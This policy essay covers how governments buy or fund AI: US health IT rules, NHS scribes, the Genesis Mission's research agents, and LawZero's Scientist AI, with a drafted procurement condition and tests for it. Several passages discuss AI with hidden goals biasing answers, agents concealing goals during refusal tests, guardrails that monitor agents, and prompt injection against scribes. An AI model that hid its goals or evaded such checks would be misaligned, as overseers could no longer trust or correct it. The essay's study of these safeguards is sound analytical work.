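ONC proposed on 29 December 2025 to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven others, including the one containing the AI disclosures. The final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. It removes only 14 criteria, but drops all 31 disclosures and the risk-management duty after almost exactly two years.

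According to National Law Review, ONC cited developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with this information. That is plausible, since a doctor responding to a sepsis alert is unlikely to read 31 facts about the tool behind it. But the reports came from the companies that had to supply the facts. Doctors on a ward may also be the wrong people to count, because a hospital committee might read the list once before turning the tool on for everyone.

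ONC's proposal also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The disclosure requirement was then less than a year old, so there had been little time to demonstrate any. California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label in a letter to ONC about the proposal. A label can have an effect even if few people read it, because the maker has to find out what is in the product to print one. A developer that had never tested its tool on patients like a hospital's would have had to let its disclosures show that.

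Several of the criteria that survived were ones that people or programmes still depended on. Commenters from rural, behavioural-health and other settings said they still relied on older ways of exchanging records, and ONC kept several of those requirements or delayed their removal. It kept the list of patients' implanted devices because a Medicare measure depends on it. A disclosure that hospitals had to use for something, such as recording why they had switched on a predictive tool, would have been harder to remove than one they could ignore. Energy Star computers had the same weakness, because their sleep modes could be turned off.

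Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, but each will have to negotiate for them alone. According to Legal 500, commenters warned that functions removed from certification could return as optional extras or premium features. ONC replied that customers probably already pay for these functions, and that separate prices would at least show them how much. Customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and, for some tools, Food and Drug Administration rules still impose duties.

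### The general model underneath

A sepsis alert may be a fairly small model trained on patient records to estimate one probability, the patient's risk of sepsis. It is non-agentic AI, and a hospital can check it by comparing the predicted risks with how many patients develop sepsis, without any theory about the model's goals. A contract requirement for accurate probabilities would probably cost its maker little to meet.

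A company may build an AI scribe on a general language model licensed from a large developer. The scribe's software sends the model a transcript with instructions to summarise it, then shows the result to the doctor for approval. Another customer may be using the same model, with tools attached, as an agent that rewrites software. The code around the model bounds the scribe by removing most of the model's affordances, in Bengio's sense, but it leaves any goals the model acquired in training.

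The scribe rules are mostly good enough for patients. The likely harm from a scribe is a wrong or missing fact in the notes, and the safety case, the audits and the clinician's review all address it. If the model can only draft a letter, a hospital would gain little from knowing whether it has goals. But the rules would do little for a government worried about loss of control, because they don't cover what other customers do with the model. If scribe makers license models from companies that develop agents, part of what the NHS pays for scribes goes to those companies.

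The NHS could extend its conditions to the model itself only by asking the scribe company, which would have to ask the developer. A scribe company that licenses a model on standard terms probably has no more bargaining power than a city buying office accounts. The NHS could instead ask for scribes that run on smaller models trained only for this job. Those models might write worse summaries, and the NHS would have to decide whether to accept that for a benefit that goes mostly to people outside its hospitals.

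NHS England warns that the "black-box nature" of third-party AI makes privacy assessments difficult, and that attackers can extract personal data by hiding instructions in text that a language model reads. The damage from such an attack could be limited if a scribe only drafts notes, but greater if it can also send messages or change records.

### Scheduling, referrals and unattended agents

Scribes are already moving beyond note-taking. The guidance lists filling in health records and detecting or suggesting tasks such as scheduling and referrals among their possible functions. According to NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, a national plan being prepared will cover "automation enabled by AI" as well as scribing. So far these documents describe suggestions that a person approves, not an agent that rings patients and moves their appointments by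 itself.

In the United States, ONC is preparing the connections that AI agents would use. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the HTI-5 rule, says that future certification will favour software interfaces that support more automation and "move beyond read-only interactions". ONC anticipates combining them with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside data and tools. The rule also keeps the existing criteria for electronic prior authorisation, in which a provider asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. A billing agent would need these interfaces, but building them is not the same as buying agents, and the rule doesn't show how many hospitals already let an agent book or bill.

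ONC had also proposed to clarify that its rules on access to health records cover autonomous AI systems, but it left this wording out of the final rule, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The existing rules still apply when automated technology is involved, and a further proposal could come before the end of 2026. ONC is therefore dropping the duty to explain purely predictive tools while accommodating AI that acts autonomously.

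Read literally, England's rule that a clinician must approve every output before anyone acts on it would keep unattended agents out of the health service. A scribe can meet the rule easily because the doctor is in the room and has to sign the notes anyway. A booking agent that waited for approval of every change would save little staff time. If hospitals start to want unattended agents, they will probably ask NHS England to relax this rule first.

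## National laboratories and science funders: agents or Scientist AI

Science ministries can pay for technology that nobody sells yet, as well as buying existing products as hospitals do. Governments have recently begun funding two very different kinds of AI this way. The US Genesis Mission plans to build AI agents that automate research, while Canada and Germany have promised LawZero up to C$300 million to develop Scientist AI.

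### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy (2025), which leads it, wants to double "the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", which would take about 7% growth a year. There is no agreed measure of scientific productivity, so the department could have trouble showing that it had succeeded, or that AI was the reason.

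The order requires the energy secretary to build and operate an American Science and Security Platform, which will connect the supercomputers of the Energy Department's national laboratories to federal scientific data. Tech Policy Press lists six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors and microelectronics. The department has 17 laboratories, including Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*.

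Under the White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the department will use the platform to train scientific foundation models, which are large models that learn from a field's data and can be adapted to particular research tasks. It will also use the platform to "create AI agents to test new hypotheses, automate research workflows, and accelerate scientific breakthroughs".

A scientific foundation model doesn't have to be an agent. One that predicts an alloy's strength from its composition has no goal and can only answer. So the Genesis Mission would probably pay for some non-agentic AI too. Bengio would object to the agents that use such models to decide what to do next.

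Because the department will operate the platform, it can limit those agents without a supplier's cooperation. It can decide which data and instruments an agent can use, how long the agent runs and which steps need a scientist's approval. The result would be bounded AI only on the platform, and developers could still sell the same models to everyone else without the limits.

The order set deadlines of 60 to 270 days for finding computing resources, cataloguing data and demonstrating a first working version, according to Mandate's summary, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The 270 days ended on 21 August 2026. A demonstration on that timetable could show that the department can connect its computers to its data, but it would be weak evidence of whether agents make good scientists. The order also couldn't supply a budget, because only Congress can appropriate money.

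### What Canada and Germany are paying for

LawZero incorporated in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The declaration, which Canada and Germany signed on 14 February 2026 at the Munich Security Conference, named LawZero as a research organisation to work with, according to AI Governance Tracker. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that Ottawa would back LawZero at a time when LawZero couldn't yet say how much it was asking for.

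On 16 September, at the ALL IN conference in Montréal, LawZero (2026) announced "up to" C$300 million from the two governments to expand its research team and secure computing power. It will open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C.

Reports differ slightly on how Canada and Germany will divide the cost. An AFP article in Unternehmen-Heute, *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, says Germany will pay half, or €100 million. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives C$150 million for Canada and €100 million for Germany, which it converts to more than C$160 million. The difference is probably due to the exchange rate. According to AFP, Germany's digital ministry said its share would support research and development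 at LawZero's new German site.

The ministers gave different reasons for the spending. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, cited "sovereign AI capacity" and building AI "on Canadian terms", and Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, cited domestic capacity and good jobs. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, called the model an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents". His deputy, Thomas Jarzombek, described it to a Berlin radio station as an AI that would watch over other AIs and had "values and morals", according to rbb's *Bundesdigitalministerium*.

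The real reason among these matters because each implies a different test of success. If the aim is jobs and domestic capacity, an office in Berlin and a data centre in Canada would be enough, even if Scientist AI never worked. Wildberger's alternative would have to be good enough for people to choose it over an agent. An AI that monitors other AIs could succeed even if agents spread everywhere.

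Jarzombek's description also doesn't fit the design, in which people would write the rules and set the highest acceptable probability of breaking one. A guardrail with its own values would be goal-directed, which Bengio wants to avoid. Jarzombek was probably simplifying for radio listeners, but a ministry that expected an AI with good values would be paying for something different.

### A grant with few visible strings

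LawZero's announcement includes no milestones, no conditions on the design and no right for either government to use the results. The words "up to" suggest that some of the money is conditional, perhaps on progress or matching costs. The clearest condition is that Germany's money must fund work in Germany.

Canada and Germany have offered to fund development, which in the earlier model means paying part of *F*, the cost of building the product. Neither government has announced that it will buy a copy of Scientist AI or require its agencies to use one. The funding isn't an advance market commitment either, because LawZero doesn't have to meet a standard and no sales are guaranteed if it does. Funding development is a sensible way to start when nobody knows whether the design will work.

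But it leaves open whether there would be demand. The US armed services did more for the integrated circuit as customers than as research funders, and Honeywell's SCOMP earned the top security rating but found few buyers. If LawZero finished a working system in 2029, for example, a Canadian ministry would still have to decide whether to buy it.

The emphasis on sovereignty could shrink the market for non-agentic AI. The Genesis Mission, the most obvious science customer, aims at American technological dominance, and its laboratories may be reluctant to depend on a system that Canada funded to get AI on Canadian terms. Export limits shrank the market for secure computers in the 1980s, and governments that each insist on their own system could have the same effect here, although Canada and Germany have pooled their money.

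LawZero has said it chose to be a non-profit to be "insulated from market and government pressures", according to the technology news site BetaKit. This partly answers the earlier worry that a successful supplier of non-agentic AI would drift toward agents once private customers asked for them, because LawZero has no shareholders to push it that way. Government pressure may be harder to escape. LawZero had raised only a little over US$35 million by August 2025, as Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, so Canada and Germany will probably become its main funders. Having two government funders helps a little, since one can continue if the other loses interest or wants something different.

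### Narrow predictors and a general scientist

Public institutions already use one kind of non-agentic AI for science, the narrow prediction model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which serves national weather services, runs a machine-learning forecast alongside its physics-based one. Biologists at public institutes look up protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model that takes a protein's sequence and returns a shape with a confidence score for each part.

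A public buyer has little to worry about with models like these. A weather service can check each forecast against the next day's weather, and the model can only produce forecasts. The Genesis Mission could train similar models for materials or fusion experiments without entering the argument about agents.

Scientist AI is supposed to reason about any subject, but nobody has shown a general system of this kind performing at the level of the leading models. LawZero's work in 2026 has mostly been on how to train one. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, describes a *generator*, which proposes ideas, and a neutral *estimator*, which judges how likely they are to be true. The generator can be imaginative because nobody has to trust its ideas. In a laboratory, it might suggest ten explanations for a failed experiment, and the estimator would give each a probability.

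The overview relies on two methods to keep goals out of the Predictor. *Consequence invariance* is the rule against rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers. *Contextualization* separates facts from statements about them. An ordinary language model trained on an advertisement containing the sentence "this drug is safe" learns to write such sentences. With contextualization, the training data would instead record that the manufacturer claimed the drug was safe, and the system would estimate separately whether it is.

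LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that its proposed training method removes one way for a model to pick up goals by accident, because the model never learns to imitate the deceptive or self-preserving people in its training text. LawZero cites Anthropic's finding that training on text that mentions bad behaviour makes a model more likely to behave that way. The finding supports the claim that models can pick up bad behaviour from training text, but it isn't evidence that LawZero's method prevents this in a large model.

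In July 2026 LawZero received computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate "core components" of Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026). Two months later, LawZero still described Scientist AI as under development in its funding announcement. The governments are therefore paying at an early stage, when the most useful result might be a fair comparison. LawZero could train an ordinary model and a Scientist AI of the same size on the same data, then measure how much accuracy, if any, the safer method loses.

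### Choosing an experiment without an agent

The White House expects its AI agents to design experiments, test hypotheses and automate research. Bengio replies that a system that only estimates probabilities can choose the experiments, and people can run them. Using probability estimates to choose experiments is standard statistics.

A good experiment is one whose result will tell you a lot about which theory is right. Let *H*(*T*) measure the uncertainty about the true theory *T*, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The expected information from an experiment *e* is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty that will remain after seeing the outcome *o*:

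$$I(e) = H(T) - \sum_{o} P(o \mid e)\, H(T \mid o, e)$$

Suppose a battery loses capacity, and two theories are equally likely. One is that its particles crack, and the other is that its electrolyte reacts with them. A laboratory can look for cracks with a microscope, which would find them 90% of the time if the cracking theory is right and 10% if the reaction theory is right. It can also run the battery hot, which would make it fail 60% of the time if the cracking theory is right and 70% if the reaction theory is right.

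| Experiment | Chance of the result if cracking | Chance of the result if reaction | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope shows cracks | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Hot battery fails | 60% | 70% | 0.008 bits |

The microscope is expected to give the laboratory about 67 times as much information. A program can calculate this using only the probabilities, which Scientist AI would provide, so ordinary code could rank a thousand possible experiments in the same way without the system needing any goals.

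The calculation can go wrong if the true explanation isn't on the list. If the battery fails because of a contaminated sample, the microscope will probably show no cracks, and the laboratory will wrongly conclude that the electrolyte caused the failure. The estimator could reserve some probability for "something else", but the generator still has to propose contamination as an explanation, and the generator is the part of the design with the least evidence behind it so far.

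The most informative experiment may be one that nobody should run. For example, the best way to test how easily a virus spreads might be to spread it deliberately. Scientists have to weigh information against danger and cost, which is a good reason for people to make the final choice of experiment even if a machine ranks the options.

### Running the experiments

Agents have a clearer advantage once the experiments start. Suppose a laboratory wants to know at which of 1,000 possible temperatures a material becomes a superconductor, and each test takes an hour and shows only whether the answer is higher or lower. An agent that picks each test after seeing the last result can halve the range each time and finish in ten hours. If a scientist approves a batch of 24 tests each morning, the first batch narrows the range to 40 temperatures and the second to two, so the answer comes on the third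 morning.

Human approval takes about two days here, and over hundreds of rounds such delays would add up. But avoiding them doesn't require a capable AI agent. A few lines of ordinary code, which anyone can read, can choose the next temperature. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 proposal uses this approach.

This doesn't remove agency altogether. If a program ranks experiments using a highly capable predictor, and a robot runs the top-ranked one and feeds back the result, the combined system is at least partly an agent, with something like a goal of learning about the theory. A fixed list of permitted experiments, a limit on running time and a person who can stop it would make it a bounded agent. I expect most disputes between the two camps to be about how many steps the machine may take between approvals.

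The better argument for agents is that research rarely follows a fixed list of steps. Instruments jam, samples leak and analysis code crashes. A simple program stops when this happens, while an agent could work out what went wrong, rewrite the code and carry on through the night.

Some recent evidence comes from AI research, where the experiments run on computers. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) points out that these graders were unusually expert, having spent months on the same questions, but that the sample was only five runs on two papers. It also notes that blind reviewers have accepted papers from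 other automated systems, one at a workshop and one in the main proceedings of a major conference.

The result suggests that agents are currently better at doing research tasks than at judging what is worth finding out, and a good estimator might help with the judging. I wouldn't put much weight on it, though, because two papers is a tiny sample and agents have been improving quickly. It also doesn't show that a Scientist AI would judge better, since nobody has given one the same test.

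A national laboratory may have its own reasons to prefer a system that can't act, somewhat as the Air Force had its own reasons to want lighter electronics for the Minuteman missile. Some of the department's laboratories handle nuclear material, and an agent with access to their data and equipment could do serious damage through a simple mistake. But strict permissions might be enough to prevent this, and the laboratory would then buy an agent with those limits instead.

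### How far C$300 million goes

The full commitment to LawZero is roughly US$215 million, at about 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar. Anthropic's computing bill of almost $9 billion for the first half of 2026 comes to about $50 million a day. The table shows how many days of that bill some public and charitable support would cover. Its second row comes from the Government of Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere to scale-up AI compute* (2024). Cohere is a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses.

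| Support | US$ million | Days of Anthropic's computing |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to LawZero by August 2025 | 35 | 0.7 |
| Canada's support for Cohere, December 2024 | 170 | 3.5 |
| Canada and Germany's commitment to LawZero | 215 | 4.3 |

Canada has promised more to Cohere alone than its C$150 million share of LawZero's funding. LawZero must pay for researchers and a second office from that funding, and will presumably spend it over several years. Even allowing for the computing that Anthropic uses to serve customers, LawZero can't train a general system at the scale of the leading models with this money unless training becomes much cheaper or someone else contributes much more.

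Funding from Canada and Germany could pay for smaller experiments and a first guardrail. LawZero expects Scientist AI to "provide guardrails for today's frontier models", so part of the funding is meant to make other companies' agents safer. The announcement names no developer that has agreed to use such a guardrail. Developers would have to let an outside system see and block their agents' actions, and they might prefer to build their own guardrails.

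LawZero's funding also limits what kind of guardrail it can make. The full design requires the guardrail to match the agents' capability. LawZero could hardly achieve that when a leading developer spends as much on computing in less than a week as LawZero's whole commitment. The short-term plan, adapting an existing language model, would be cheaper. But that model would already have had ordinary training, so the first guardrail from this funding may not be a Scientist AI.

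## A purchase condition for Scientist AI, drafted and tested

Canada and Germany are paying LawZero to develop Scientist AI, but neither government has announced what criteria a system must meet to qualify as one. An agency that wanted to buy the system would have to set them. Suppose a medicines agency receives thousands of reports each year about patients who fell ill after taking a drug. It wants a system that estimates how likely it is that the drug caused each illness, without taking any action, and it wants evidence that the system has no goal that its answers could advance. This agency is hypothetical, and the condition drafted for it below is an illustration that neither LawZero nor any government has proposed.

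### Writing the properties down

Most of the condition can come from the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, who give a reason for each property. Training should use a fixed set of data and change only the model's internal settings, because a system that earns rewards from the outside world has an incentive to alter it. Even a reward for accurate long-term forecasts could favour a system that made events more predictable. The system should keep no memory between questions, because an agent needs somewhere to store its goals and its picture of its own situation. It should only be able to report how probable an answer is.

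A supplier could claim all of this without changing its product, just as it could have claimed neutrality under GSA's drafts. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) describe how a buyer can make such principles checkable by turning each one into a requirement and putting it in the tender as a mandatory feature, a scoring criterion or an acceptance test. "Human control" might become a clause saying that staff can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. Abbasi and colleagues drew the method from a review of earlier research and have not yet tried it in a real tender.

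Applied to the medicines agency, it gives something like this:

| Clause | What the supplier promises | How the agency checks |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The system returns a probability with its reasons, or declines to answer. It can't send messages, run programs or change records. | Inspection |
| Memory | Each answer depends only on the current question. | Inspection, plus a repeat test |
| Surrounding software | Any program that acts on the answers follows written rules that the agency has approved. | Inspection |
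| Probabilities | Stated probabilities match how often the answers turn out to be true. | Testing on hidden cases |
| Impossible questions | The system declines a question that contradicts itself. | Testing |
| Training | Nobody rewarded the model, or chose between versions of it, for the effects of its answers. | The developer's records |
| Updates | Each new version passes the same checks before the agency uses it. | All of the above |

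The agency can check the actions clause by running the system on a computer with no outside connection and examining its output. For the memory clause, it can ask a question, ask a thousand others, and then repeat the original. The answer should not change. However, the 2026 design sometimes estimates a probability by averaging over randomly chosen explanations, so a compliant system could give 71% one day and 72% the next. The agency would have to make the system use the same random numbers both times.

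### What testing can settle

Calibration is the easiest behaviour to test, but the agency needs many test cases. If the system gives 200 answers a probability of 80%, about 160 should be true. The count for a well-calibrated system would vary by chance, usually between about 149 and 171. If the agency accepted any count in that range, a system whose "80%" answers were true only 75% of the time would pass more often than not. With 2,000 such answers, it would almost always fail.

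A system can also be perfectly calibrated and useless. If the drug was the cause in 10% of reports, a program that answers "10%" every time passes the test without telling anyone anything. The agency could guard against this with the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the stated probability for a case, and *o* is 1 if the drug turned out to be the cause and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A system that always answers 10% scores 0.09. Suppose instead that a system gives 50% to 150 suspicious cases in every 1,000 and 3% to the rest. If the drug is the cause in about half of the suspicious cases, the system scores about 0.062. The draft could set a pass mark of 0.07, for example.

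The clause on impossible questions addresses a mathematical gap that Bengio and colleagues point out. The probability of *Y* given *X* is the probability of both together divided by the probability of *X*. If *X* can't happen, this is zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective. A hidden preference could therefore shape a model's answers to impossible questions without reducing its accuracy on others. The agency can test for this by slipping in records of patients who both took and never took the drug, and checking that the system declines to answer.

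None of these tests can show that a system has no goals. Bengio and colleagues concede a similar limit to their 2026 safety argument, which depends on dangerous models being rare among those that training could produce. Testers could refute that claim by finding many dangerous models, but finding none would not prove it.

### The clause that needs the developer's records

The 2026 paper applies consequence invariance, the rule against rewarding a model for the effects of its answers, both to training and to choosing which saved version to release.

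The rule about choosing versions is easier to break by accident. Suppose a supplier trains ten versions properly on fixed data, gives each one to a different hospital for a month, and sells the version whose hospital had the fewest complications. The training followed the rule, but the supplier then chose a version by the effects of its answers in the world. That method would favour a version with distorted probabilities if they changed doctors' behaviour in ways that reduced complications.

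This is awkward for a health agency, which normally judges a product by whether patients do better. The draft would have to require testing on past cases and keep patient outcomes from the people who choose between versions. The supplier could still learn from those outcomes, because the 2026 rule lets a developer add them to the data for a later training run as ordinary facts to explain. The agency could also run one trial to decide whether to use the system. That decision is also a kind of selection, but a single yes or no gives a supplier much less to optimise for than a monthly league table.

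The agency would need the developer's training code, its data sources, a list of every stage of training and the reason for choosing the final version. It would also need a way to detect a false list. The developer could, for example, save the model at 1,000 points during training, so that an inspector could rerun some of the stretches in between and compare the results. If the developer had hidden an extra reward in 20 of the stretches, an inspector who reran 100 at random would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The reruns would use about a tenth as much computing as the original training, which is cheap for a small model and very expensive for a large one.

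Rerunning the training shows only that the developer trained the model as described. The agency would still be relying on the 2026 paper's assumptions to conclude that this kind of training leaves a model without goals.

### A question-answerer inside someone else's loop

Suppose the system passes every check, and a year later the agency's own staff write a program that turns it into an agent. The program prompts the model for the follow-up a skilled investigator would do next, then emails the hospital or orders the laboratory test. It includes the result in the next prompt, which also gives the model a memory.

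The surrounding-software clause has to bind the agency as well as the supplier, and cover use as well as purchase, because a clause that binds only the supplier wouldn't restrict what the agency does with the system. Bengio and colleagues want explicit, audited criteria for every choice the surrounding code makes. The draft could add that a person must approve any action whose result goes into the next question. A program that emails a doctor whenever the probability passes 90% would then be allowed, while the investigating loop would need a person's approval at every turn. An employee could still click "approve" 300 times a day without checking, so the agency would also have to limit the number of turns.

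### A reasoning model with its tools removed

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers make one by training an ordinary language model through trial and error, rewarding it when its final answer is right. Suppose a leading developer offers such a model without tools or memory, and it gets the best Brier score of any bid.

The model passes inspection and testing, so only the training clause can exclude it, and that clause is ambiguous. It might not cover a model whose rewards all came from a fixed answer key, such as solutions to mathematics problems, because the key doesn't depend on the answers' effects in the world. In practice the developer has probably also rewarded the model for pleasing raters or finishing tasks, and the records would show that. The 2026 design also avoids starting from an ordinary language model. If the draft also required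 that, it would exclude almost everything now on sale.

The agency has a good argument for buying the model anyway. The model can't send or remember anything, and its probabilities are the most accurate on offer, so patients are probably better off. But a model with hidden goals could still bias its answers about a few drugs, and a test on thousands of ordinary cases might miss the bias. The developer may also be selling the same model with tools to everyone else, which matters only if the agency is trying to reduce the danger from AI agents in general as well as protect its own patients. An agency concerned only with its patients should probably accept the bid and call the product bounded AI. One that wants to bring a different kind of AI to market has to reject the bid, and should expect to explain to its auditors why it chose the less accurate system.

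### A guardrail that blocks actions

A guardrail appears to breach the actions clause, since stopping an agent changes what happens. Bengio and colleagues resolve this by having the Predictor only estimate the risk, while separate, auditable code does the blocking. The draft can allow this if the agency sets the risk threshold itself.

But the arrangement assumes that blocking is the safe choice. Blocking an agent from deleting a file is usually harmless, but blocking it from restarting a stalled insulin pump could kill the patient. The contract would have to specify what happens after each kind of block, for example that the pump sounds an alarm and a nurse takes over.

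Small risks also add up. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with less than a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and an agent takes 1,000 actions that each fall just under the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 63%. Keeping the total near 1% would require a limit of about one in 100,000 per action, and checking a figure that small would take perhaps a million test cases. The 2026 paper suggests a budget for total risk across a deployment as one solution but leaves the details to future work.

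The draft's worst problem is that LawZero's planned first guardrail, adapted from an existing language model, would fail the training clause. An agency could exempt guardrails until a set date, but it would then be buying ordinary AI under a Scientist AI label. It would be more honest to buy the early version as a guardrail, judge it by how many harmful actions it catches, and keep the training clause for its successor.

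### Buying agents that refuse illegal orders

The main alternative to this draft is to buy agents and limit what they do. Bengio and colleagues think narrow agents, such as a self-driving car or a laboratory robot, might be safe to run if their abilities are limited enough, although several such agents could still collude.

A more ambitious version of the condition would cover general agents. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, warn that as agents approach the skill of human experts at a computer, they will be able to do more things that would be crimes if a person did them. They propose that developers design agents to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which criticises the idea, summarises it as requiring an agent to refuse an illegal act even when the act would serve the person it works for. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents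 Must Follow the Law*, want government officials to verify that an agent will do so before they give it any public power.

The law has some advantages as a standard. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* notes that it comes from a small set of recognised sources, is usually more precise than morality, and has courts to settle disagreements. Obeying the law is especially important for AI agents that work for government. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, also from the Institute, points out that soldiers and civil servants must obey the law themselves and can refuse an unlawful order. An obedient AI system that replaced a whole department would remove that check.

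This condition is also much easier to meet than the draft for Scientist AI. The medicines agency could keep an agent that gathers records and chases hospitals for missing details, and require it to refuse to open a file it has no legal right to see. Existing developers could probably supply such an agent. The agency could test it with several hundred unlawful instructions, some disguised, and count the refusals.

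The weakness is that clever systems will find gaps in the law, and using a gap is legal by definition, as the Institute for Law & AI admits. Testing an agent with unlawful instructions also shows only how it responds to such instructions. If Bengio is right that a capable agent might hide its goals, it could refuse every unlawful instruction during the test. A buyer may also not want refusals. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" wording is compatible with a law-following agent, but the software would be deciding what is lawful in the middle of an operation, and the department had already objected to a supplier having that kind of control.

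To close the loopholes, the institute proposes that Congress approve specific government uses of AI in sensitive areas such as criminal investigation, after seeing the system's design and test results. Congress would approve narrow AI in advance. A drug-reaction predictor would probably qualify, but a general Scientist AI might not, even though it couldn't act.

### Asking the supplier to make the case

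An agency could also ask every bidder for a safety case instead of specifying the design. English hospitals already require this kind of documented argument for AI scribes. In *Safety Cases for Procurement of AI*, a prize-winning student project, Nicolai (2024) argues that governments could do this without changing their procurement frameworks. The supplier would have to answer the question "How do you know that your system is safe enough?"

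This treats different designs fairly. A Scientist AI supplier would base its argument on its training records, and an agent's supplier would base its argument on permissions, monitoring and a tested way to switch the agent off. It also follows Romina Garrido's advice from the Chilean case to describe the problem and let suppliers propose the solution. If a well-contained agent is safe enough, the agency gets a more useful product.

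The agency still has to judge the argument, and a large company can afford better writers. Orange Book evaluators struggled even with detailed written criteria, and the criteria for a safety case are looser. A safety case might also leave out what the same model does for the supplier's other customers, as the rules for scribes do.

For most public work, a bounded agent with a safety case is probably the better purchase. It does more, several companies can supply it, and the agency can check most of what matters. The stronger condition makes sense where the agency wants a judgement rather than an action, and where a biased judgement would be hard to notice. The two can also work together. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as a complement to wider controls, where the predictor estimates the risk of a step such as installing a software patch, and independent checks surround the whole system.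 But if a government bought only bounded agents, it would give new companies no reason to start supplying non-agentic AI.

### Promising to buy before the product exists

The draft condition on its own is useless for that supplier because nobody could meet it today. An advance market commitment to buy from whoever meets it could give the supplier a reason to try.

The best-known example was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Companies agreed to supply poorer countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. They got about twice that for the first doses, with the pledged money covering the difference. Deliveries began in 2010, and within about a decade more than 150 million children had received the vaccine.

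How much of this the commitment caused is still disputed. One company had sold an earlier pneumococcal vaccine in rich countries since 2000, and two companies had finished or nearly finished broader versions when the donors signed the agreement in 2009. The money therefore probably paid for factory capacity and earlier deliveries more than for invention. Critics thought $3.50 was too much for companies already earning billions from the same vaccines elsewhere. Scientist AI is much further from completion than those vaccines were, so the case is weak evidence that a commitment would get it built.

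Britain is trying the idea on AI hardware. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* includes a £150 million advance commitment to buy novel chips from start-ups and British chip designers, part of £400 million in chip purchases for a new national supercomputer. An earlier £100 million promise covered chips for running trained models, if they met set performance standards. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* reports that ministers modelled the earlier promise on Britain's COVID vaccine purchases, and that the science secretary, Liz Kendall, admitted the sum "sounds small compared to the billions being spent" in the US and China.

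This kind of promise works better for chips than for Scientist AI, because a laboratory can measure a chip's speed and power use, and the government needs chips for its supercomputer anyway.

### Finding the break-even price

Suppose several governments promise to buy 150 agency-years of a medical Scientist AI, where an agency-year is one agency's use of it for a year. (All the figures in this example are assumptions.) The supplier must spend *D* = $120 million on development before it can take the test. Serving each agency costs it *c* = $0.4 million a year. It thinks it has a probability *q* = 50% of passing, and that if it passes, there is a probability *h* = 90% that the governments will keep their promise. With *N* agency-years, it breaks even on average at a price of:

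$$p^* = c + \frac{D}{q\,h\,N}$$

That comes to $2.18 million per agency-year. At $2 million the supplier should decline, and at $2.5 million it expects to make about $22 million. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even price, $ million per agency-year | Total promise, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.18 | 327 |
| Only a 25% chance of passing | 3.96 | 593 |
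| Only a 60% chance that governments pay | 3.07 | 460 |
| A grant covers half the development cost | 1.29 | 193 |
| Development costs $5 billion | 74.47 | 11,171 |

The last row is closer to a general system trained at large scale. It would need a commitment more than seven times the size of the one for vaccines.

The governments spend the same on average with or without the grant, although the grant row looks cheaper. In the first row, they have a 45% chance of paying $327 million, or $147 million on average. With the grant, they pay $60 million for certain and have a 45% chance of paying another $193 million, which also averages $147 million. However, they lose the $60 million if the system fails.

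A grant lowers the governments' overall cost when the supplier is averse to risk, as a small supplier must be. Moreira Tomei and colleagues value a risky investment at its expected return minus a penalty, which is the standard deviation of the return multiplied by a number for how cautious the investor is. With that number set at 0.3, the supplier needs $3.06 million per agency-year without a grant, and the governments pay $207 million on average. With the grant, the average falls to $177 million. LawZero's funding from Canada and Germany already works like the grant, so a purchase commitment could follow once there is something specific to test.

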